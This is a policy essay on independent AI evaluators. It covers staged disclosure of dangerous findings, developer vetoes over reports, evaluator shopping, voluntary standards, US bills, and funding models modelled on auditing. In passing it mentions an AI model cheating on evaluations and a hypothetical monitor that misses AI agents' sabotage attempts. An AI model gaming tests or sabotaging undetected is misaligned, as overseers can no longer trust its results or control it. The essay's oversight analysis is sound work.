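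The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts, and changed its mind. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. The NIH said the board had considered clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease, and security information. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka attributed the change to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health, since the work suggested that viruses already circulating needed few changes to spread this way.

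Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who had voted to publish only one of the papers, criticised how it had reached this decision in a letter to the NIH, as The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reported. Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* reported that the government accepted the board's advice on April 20. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, when the blog emptywheel quoted press coverage of its publication.

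The outcome does not show who was right about the danger. No publicly known attack has drawn on the papers, but publication could have raised the chance of a rare catastrophe without causing one in the years since. Partial publication also depended on a system for sharing the withheld details, and the government had not built one by the time the board voted again. Evaluators should therefore choose their trusted readers and agree on terms with them before finding anything dangerous.

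Restricted release is easier to defend for most AI flaws than it was for the H5N1 papers, because fewer people need the details. Laboratories around the world watch for dangerous changes in flu viruses, so listing everyone who could benefit from the papers would have been hard. By contrast, only a few developers can fix a jailbreak, and an evaluator can contact all of them.

Finally, the board could move from redaction to publication, but it could not have undone publication. Waiting delayed useful research by several months, but publishing at once would have ended the debate whether or not the board understood the risk.

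### Starting from the most restricted setting

Apollo Research decides how openly to share each project based on the project's security needs and whether the benefits of sharing outweigh the risks, a policy it calls "differential publishing". Every new project starts at the most restricted level, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so. Apollo also limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical and redacts it from its published work.

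This rule is compatible with the AAIMES Network's advice to maximise transparency by default if they apply at different stages. Staff can keep a project private while they work out what it might reveal, then publish everything except the parts they have a specific reason to withhold.

Under Apollo's default, projects may stay secret because nobody gets around to disclosing them. The researchers will have moved on to the next model, and the developer is unlikely to complain. Secrecy can also hide an evaluator's own mistakes. An evaluator that adopts the default should set a date for reviewing each project, perhaps 90 days after the work ends, and have someone outside the project team ask why each restriction is still necessary. Facts about the engagement itself, such as payment, access and time, should still be public unless there is a strong reason to hide them.

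### Four levels of release

An evaluator can choose a different level for each part of its findings.

| Level | What people get | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | The judgment, the evaluator's confidence in it and the type of evidence behind it | Nearly all the evidence is dangerous or secret | Readers have to trust the evaluator |
| Method without working detail | The design of the test, the number of runs, the scores and the margins of error, but no working prompts or dangerous answers | Most tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Outsiders can judge the design but cannot repeat the test exactly |
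| Full release to vetted readers | Everything, for named people who have agreed to protect it | The result is important and disputed, or other developers need to fix the same flaw | Details can leak, and whoever picks the readers can favour friendly ones |
| Full release | Tasks, prompts, code and transcripts | The material is harmless and the evaluator will not need the test again | Nobody can take it back, and later models may train on it |

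METR's November assessment of Anthropic is close to the first level, because Anthropic had redacted most of the important evidence. OpenAI's account of METR's work on o3 is closer to the second, because it describes the cheating and how often it happened.

METR also acted as a vetted reader in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025). Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR judged that the company had good reasons for its redactions and had marked them accurately. METR's judgment is useful evidence that Anthropic was not hiding anything important, but it would be more convincing if someone other than Anthropic had chosen the reader. An evaluator could pick one reader, let the developer pick another, and ask a government institute to supply a third.

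In a hypothetical test of whether a model helps beginners plan dangerous biology experiments, the evaluator could tell the public that the model gave substantial help, and publish the number of participants, the scores with and without the model, and the scoring method. It could give the questions and answers to two biosecurity experts and a government institute, and ask them to state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It should never publish the dangerous answers in full. If the experts disagree with the evaluator, the evaluator should say so in its report.

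### When the developer blocks the report

The hardest case arises when an evaluator has already signed a contract that lets the developer block publication, either explicitly or in effect. Suppose the evaluator finds that the developer's monitoring system misses most sabotage attempts by the developer's own AI agents. The developer refuses to let it publish this finding and continues to tell the public that outsiders have reviewed the system. The danger is real but not imminent enough to meet the conditions for an emergency report to the authorities.

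If Anthropic had used its veto over METR's October 20 review, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

The evaluator should first offer the developer a version with only the conclusion, which tests whether the objection is about secrets. It can also look for another way to get the evidence. Under its contract for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could freely publish any part of its evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public. An evaluator with similar rights can wait for the model's release and repeat its tests as an ordinary customer. This works well for a finding about a released model's abilities, but not for one about a monitoring system that only the developer can see.

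If neither approach works, the evaluator can resign publicly and explain why:

> We have ended our work with Developer A because it would not let us publish our conclusions about its monitoring system. The public should not treat our involvement as evidence that the system works.

This short statement reveals no secret about the system, and it stops the developer from using the evaluator's name to reassure people. The evaluator will probably lose its access and any fees, and other developers may hesitate to hire it. The developer can reply that the work was poor, and the evaluator will be unable to answer with evidence. Readers may also imagine a worse problem than the one the evaluator found. If the contract makes its own terms confidential, even making the statement may be a breach.

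Financial regulation makes this easier for auditors. When the auditor of an American public company resigns, the company must announce it within four business days and describe certain recent disagreements with the auditor. The company must also publicly file a letter from the auditor stating whether the auditor agrees with that account. An AI evaluator has no comparable right unless it negotiates one.

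Stating only that the work has ended is much safer legally, but it tells the public very little, because engagements often end when the project is finished or the money runs out. The statement is more informative if the evaluator keeps a register that describes every engagement in the same few terms, such as "completed and published" or "completed, report not published". The contract should allow these descriptions, since a court might otherwise treat them as a prearranged signal that leaks confidential information. An evaluator that cannot afford a lawsuit may have to settle for this limited disclosure.

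Breaching the contract gives the public the most information but does the evaluator the most harm. The developer could sue for damages and ask a court to block further publication. Other developers would have good reason to refuse access to the evaluator, and perhaps to other evaluators as well, so the public could know less about later models. Michael Lynn's talk on Cisco's routers alerted customers to a serious flaw, but Lynn gave up a job to deliver it and ended up under a permanent court order.

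Members of the public have less to gain from a breach of contract in this case than Cisco's customers did, because the customers could install an update once they knew about the flaw, while the public cannot repair a developer's internal monitoring. An evaluator should consider breaking its contract only if people face serious harm that they could avoid by knowing about it, and the authorities have had a chance to act but haven't. Even then, it should get legal advice and publish only what people need to protect themselves.

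When a developer blocks a report, the evaluator should usually resign publicly, because this corrects the false reassurance without revealing confidential evidence. The evaluator should resign within days of the final refusal, and before the developer names it in another system card.

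## Making the rules hold when evaluators compete

If an evaluator turns down a bad contract, a competitor may soon sign it. The public then gets the same misleading assurance, and the evaluator has lost the fee, the access and any chance to improve the terms. This is a good argument for rules that bind every evaluator, but a much weaker one for accepting the contract.

### Whether someone else would take the work

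Suppose a developer wants outsiders to test its model but insists on a veto over their report. The case for accepting depends on four claims: another evaluator will take the job, that evaluator's work will be no better for the public, refusing has a significant downside, and the refusal will have no effect beyond this job.

Clients do shop around, as banks did before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk of the mortgages behind the securities.

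AI developers have alternatives too. Accenture took on Anthropic's evaluation work even though it does not meet the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* explains that developers of any size can have Scale AI test their models, then choose whether to share the results with the US government's AI institute. A developer with that option has less reason to hire an evaluator that insists on publishing.

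The more evaluators a developer can approach, the more likely it is that one will accept work the others refuse. If five evaluators could do the work and each independently refuses with probability 0.9, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The developer therefore finds one that accepts about 41% of the time. With ten evaluators, this rises to about 65%.

| Evaluators able to do the work | Developer finds a taker if each refuses 90% of the time | Developer finds a taker if each refuses 99% of the time | All the others refuse, if each does so 90% of the time |
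|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 2% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 66% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 39% |

An evaluator deciding whether to refuse should look at the last column, which gives the chance that its refusal would leave the developer with no evaluator. With five evaluators, that chance is about two in three. Even with ten, it is high enough for a refusal to matter.

The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that all evaluators are equally scrupulous. If one of the five would accept half the time and each of the others only 5% of the time, the developer finds a willing evaluator about 59% of the time. If one evaluator accepts everything, the developer always finds one. Rules therefore have to apply to the least careful evaluator, which is usually the least likely to adopt them voluntarily.

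It is too pessimistic in another respect, because evaluators that follow the same published rule tend to refuse the same engagements. If ten evaluators always made the same choice and refused 90% of the time, the developer would find a willing evaluator only 10% of the time.

Evaluators also differ in credibility and skill. A developer that wants to reassure regulators needs an evaluator they respect. If regulators respect only three of the ten evaluators, the chance that at least one suitable evaluator will accept the work falls from 65% to 27%. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that experts with both testing skill and deep subject knowledge were scarce. Big consultancies have since entered the field, but a developer still can't easily replace a team of virologists with a consultancy.

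When a developer can block an evaluator's findings, the more people trust the evaluator, the more harm it does by putting its name on the test. This also weakens the argument that a careful evaluator might as well accept the work because it would do a better job than its replacement. That argument does hold if the evaluator can publish its findings and describe their limits.

When an evaluator publicly refuses a job, the next evaluator learns what the developer asked for, and readers have a reason to ask whether the replacement accepted the same terms. Organisations that rate developers can add to the pressure by giving low scores to those that refuse access, but this can make their ratings less credible. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, lost credibility with some Google DeepMind staff after it initially rated Google poorly on security because the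 company had disclosed little. A rater can avoid this by scoring openness separately from safety.

The argument that someone else will do the work would excuse almost anything, including Netragard's sale of an exploit to Hacking Team. When the work itself is dangerous, each additional supplier creates another copy that thieves could steal, so refusing can reduce the danger even if the client finds someone else.

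### What the voluntary standards cover

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 comes closest to a common rulebook for evaluators. The full title of version 1, dated December 2025, refers to "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency, and discloses that METR staff contributed to it. AEF-1 requires people to step aside if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company being evaluated. It also has the gaps on job ties and donors that Bak-Coleman criticised.

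The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report presents the developers' view and describes what member companies do without prescribing anything. It lists independence of judgement among the features of a good assessment, but would let a developer's own staff carry out some "open-ended" assessments if they are separate enough from the team that did the original tests. It recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and gives them no right to publish. It leaves funding, accreditation and protocols for sharing findings for later work.

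Governments have concentrated on how evaluators run tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also advised evaluators on what to publish, has nine countries and the European Union as members. Its *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. For example, it recommends setting aside 20% to 30% of the questions for the final result, so that evaluators do not tune their prompts on the questions that produce their reported results.

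The network's guidance has no section on independence, the terms of access or the right to publish. It also excludes red-teaming, tests of AI agents and tests of how models tend to behave, which make up much of the work that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular do. But it does treat preregistration, in which researchers agree on their aims and methods before collecting data, as best practice. This would help with bad contracts, because a developer will find it harder to drop an awkward test unnoticed if the evaluator has published the plan.

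A developer could follow both the Frontier Model Forum's report and the government guidance and still suppress every unfavourable finding. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is therefore the best starting point for a shared rule, although that Forum cannot stop non-members from accepting terms that its members refuse. The AI Evaluator Forum should require its members to refuse the five clauses that ought to end a negotiation, such as one giving the developer a veto over the report. Any member that makes an exception should have to announce it before the work starts. A small evaluator with no other income might sometimes need an exception, but readers would know about it, and competing members could not make their own exceptions in secret.

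Evaluators must be careful how they agree on such a rule, because American competition law restricts joint refusals to deal. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. In 1978 it had struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society said protected public safety. Rules about publication and conflicts of interest are easier to defend than rules about price. Evaluators should still keep fees out of the standard, publish it, and let each organisation decide for itself which jobs to take.

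### What laws and bills require

A law can apply to evaluators that would never adopt a voluntary standard. American legislators have tried several approaches, which Kalkar and colleagues surveyed in November 2026.

| Measure | Who must use an outside evaluator | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No body named |
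| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Nobody | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | Nobody | The state's Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five evaluators |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | The US Department of Commerce |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft June 2026 | Frontier developers, every six months | CAISI |

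Illinois requires audits, but nobody approves the auditors in advance. They have to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, so a developer could look for the most lenient firm that meets that description. California lets evaluators earn official recognition by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require developers to hire them. The two laws would work much better together, and Illinois could fix part of the problem before 2028 by accepting only auditors that California or a federal agency has approved.

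In Connecticut, a developer that passes an evaluation by an approved evaluator can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This gives developers a reason to choose an approved evaluator over a cheaper, unapproved one. It also makes a lenient evaluation more valuable to them, so the state will need to check the evaluators' work.

The two federal proposals would require developers to undergo assessment and assessors to hold a licence, which is the right basic design. But the Great American AI Act would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would help an evaluator whose honest report angers a developer, but it would also protect one that carelessly passed a dangerous model. Congress could protect evaluators who give warnings in good faith, as it protects auditors who report to the SEC, while leaving evaluators liable if they negligently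 present a model as safe.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence under the bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026. Kalkar and colleagues write that the draft would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people. A lenient evaluator would then be especially useful to a developer, since its finding could keep the government from acting. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording. Congress should not replace a state's audit requirement with a weaker one.

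The companies' pledge under the White House accord to use outside evaluators is voluntary, so it does not stop them from replacing an evaluator whose conclusions they dislike.

Most of these measures cover only catastrophic risks. In most states, a company seeking approval for a children's chatbot or a tool that screens job applicants could still shop around for a lenient evaluator.

### How security testers and accountants did it

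Computer-security companies set up their own accreditation body, CREST, as a nonprofit in Britain in 2006. It accredits companies that test computer systems and examines individual testers. Member companies sign a code of conduct, and clients can complain if a company breaks it. Membership is voluntary, but it became valuable because important customers asked for it. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, for example, has financial firms hire CREST-accredited testers to simulate attacks on their systems.

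AI evaluation could develop the same way, without an act of Congress. Insurers could offer better terms to developers that use accredited evaluators, and government departments could refuse to buy a model without a report from one. Developers could still use anyone they liked, but an assessment by an unaccredited firm would be worth less to them.

CREST's history also shows that exams are an imperfect safeguard. In August 2020, folders of notes on its exams appeared online, and NCC Group, one of the largest testing companies, admitted that some of its internal training material had leaked. CREST depends on its members for money, so disciplining the biggest ones is awkward. An accreditor for AI evaluators would face the same difficulty, with far fewer members.

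American accountants relied on self-regulation until it failed badly. Large accounting firms reviewed one another under a programme run by their professional association. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in late 2001 and gave it a clean report, which Andersen announced in January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. Firms that expect their competitors to review them have a reason to review those competitors leniently.

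The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Any firm that audits an American public company must register with the board. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and it can fine firms or bar them from auditing these companies. Only two of its five members may be current or former certified public accountants. The SEC approves the board's budget, most of which public companies pay through a compulsory fee.

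The new system made it easier for an auditor to refuse to approve doubtful accounts, because any replacement would face the same rules and the same inspectors. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and inspection has weaknesses too. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired staff from the board and used leaked lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty.

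The accountants' model suits AI evaluators better than CREST's because there are few frontier developers. CREST's members have thousands of possible customers, so losing one does them little harm. An AI evaluator that annoys a single developer may lose a large part of its work, so it needs a regulator that no developer or evaluator can threaten. Accreditation is worth having until such a regulator exists.

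### Whether licences would entrench a few firms

Licences can protect the firms that already have them. A big consultancy can afford a compliance department more easily than a ten-person nonprofit can. Existing evaluators might also help write the licensing exams and favour their own methods. Kalkar and colleagues cite a concern that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same social circles and think alike about AI risk. A licensing board drawn from those circles could shut out people who disagree.

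The record in finance supports part of this objection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002 did drive out small firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies after the reforms. But the firms that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients seemed to get better audits from their replacements, so the public was better off without many of them. A few giant firms had dominated the auditing of large companies long before 2002, so the reforms cannot be the main cause of their dominance.

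Credit rating agencies are a more worrying example. For decades, American regulators recognised only a few, so those agencies faced little competition from newcomers, while banks could still choose among them. Licensing evaluators but letting developers choose among them could therefore combine the disadvantages of a closed market with those of shopping around.

But the market is not open even without licensing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers already decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that the field is concentrated in well-resourced places. Developers don't publish their criteria, and an evaluator they turn away cannot appeal. A public licensing body could be more open if it published its rules and heard appeals.

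Its rules should also leave room for small organisations. Kalkar and colleagues propose licences for particular kinds of work, so a team of biologists would not have to prove that it could test hacking skill. Specialists could also join a group in which one organisation takes responsibility for the result. The requirements would depend on the evaluator's size, so a small one might need written procedures and conflict declarations, while a large one might need a compliance team.

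A licensing body should also be slow to prescribe technical methods, because few have yet been shown to work. It can already check whether an evaluator takes contingent pay, protects its access keys, reports its limits and keeps the right to publish. The first licences should depend mainly on such conduct, and rules about methods should follow as evidence improves. This would also make it harder for established evaluators to keep newcomers out by getting their favourite tests made mandatory.

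### Having someone else choose and pay the evaluator

Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed evaluator. A pooled fund would take that choice away. Kalkar and colleagues, who work at AI evaluation organisations that might benefit from such a fund, propose one that would work roughly as follows:

1. The law makes developers pay a fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work their models are likely to need.
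2. A public or nonprofit body decides which evaluators qualify. A separately governed administrator manages the money.
3. Qualified evaluators bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. An independent committee checks their skill, security and conflicts of interest before it compares prices. If several are suitable, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
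5. The developer can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it cannot choose a replacement.
6. The administrator pays for completed stages of work, whatever the evaluator finds.

An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If the evidence was still inadequate, the evaluator could report that as its finding, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the first evaluator could veto, which would help expose lenient evaluators. Another part would support training and new organisations.

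The United States already funds some safety reviews this way. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. In Britain, the financial regulator can appoint an expert to examine a firm and make the firm pay.

A voluntary pool would be easier to start. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies set up an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. The fund would give evaluators steadier income than individual contracts or donations. But the Forum's members are the developers under evaluation, so the Forum should have no say over which evaluators get the money.

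Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, shows the limits of a voluntary fund. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so the company could not take the money back after an unwelcome decision. But the trust needs more money from time to time, and Meta decides whether to provide it. If AI developers set up a similar trust, they should commit enough money for several years at the start and have no power over appointments or renewals.

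Unless a law requires developers to give evaluators access, a pooled fund could pay an excellent team that no developer lets in. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a committee could not run a competition before each release. It could instead assign an evaluator to each developer for two or three years. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators to reduce the risk that they grow too close to the company. Where only one organisation has the necessary skills, the fund could rotate the people who lead the work.

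An evaluator should still be free to refuse work that the fund assigns. The administrator should ask why and publish a summary of the reason. If the evaluator refused because of the developer's terms, the administrator should make the developer change them before offering the work to another evaluator. Otherwise the administrator would be helping the developer find an evaluator willing to accept those terms.
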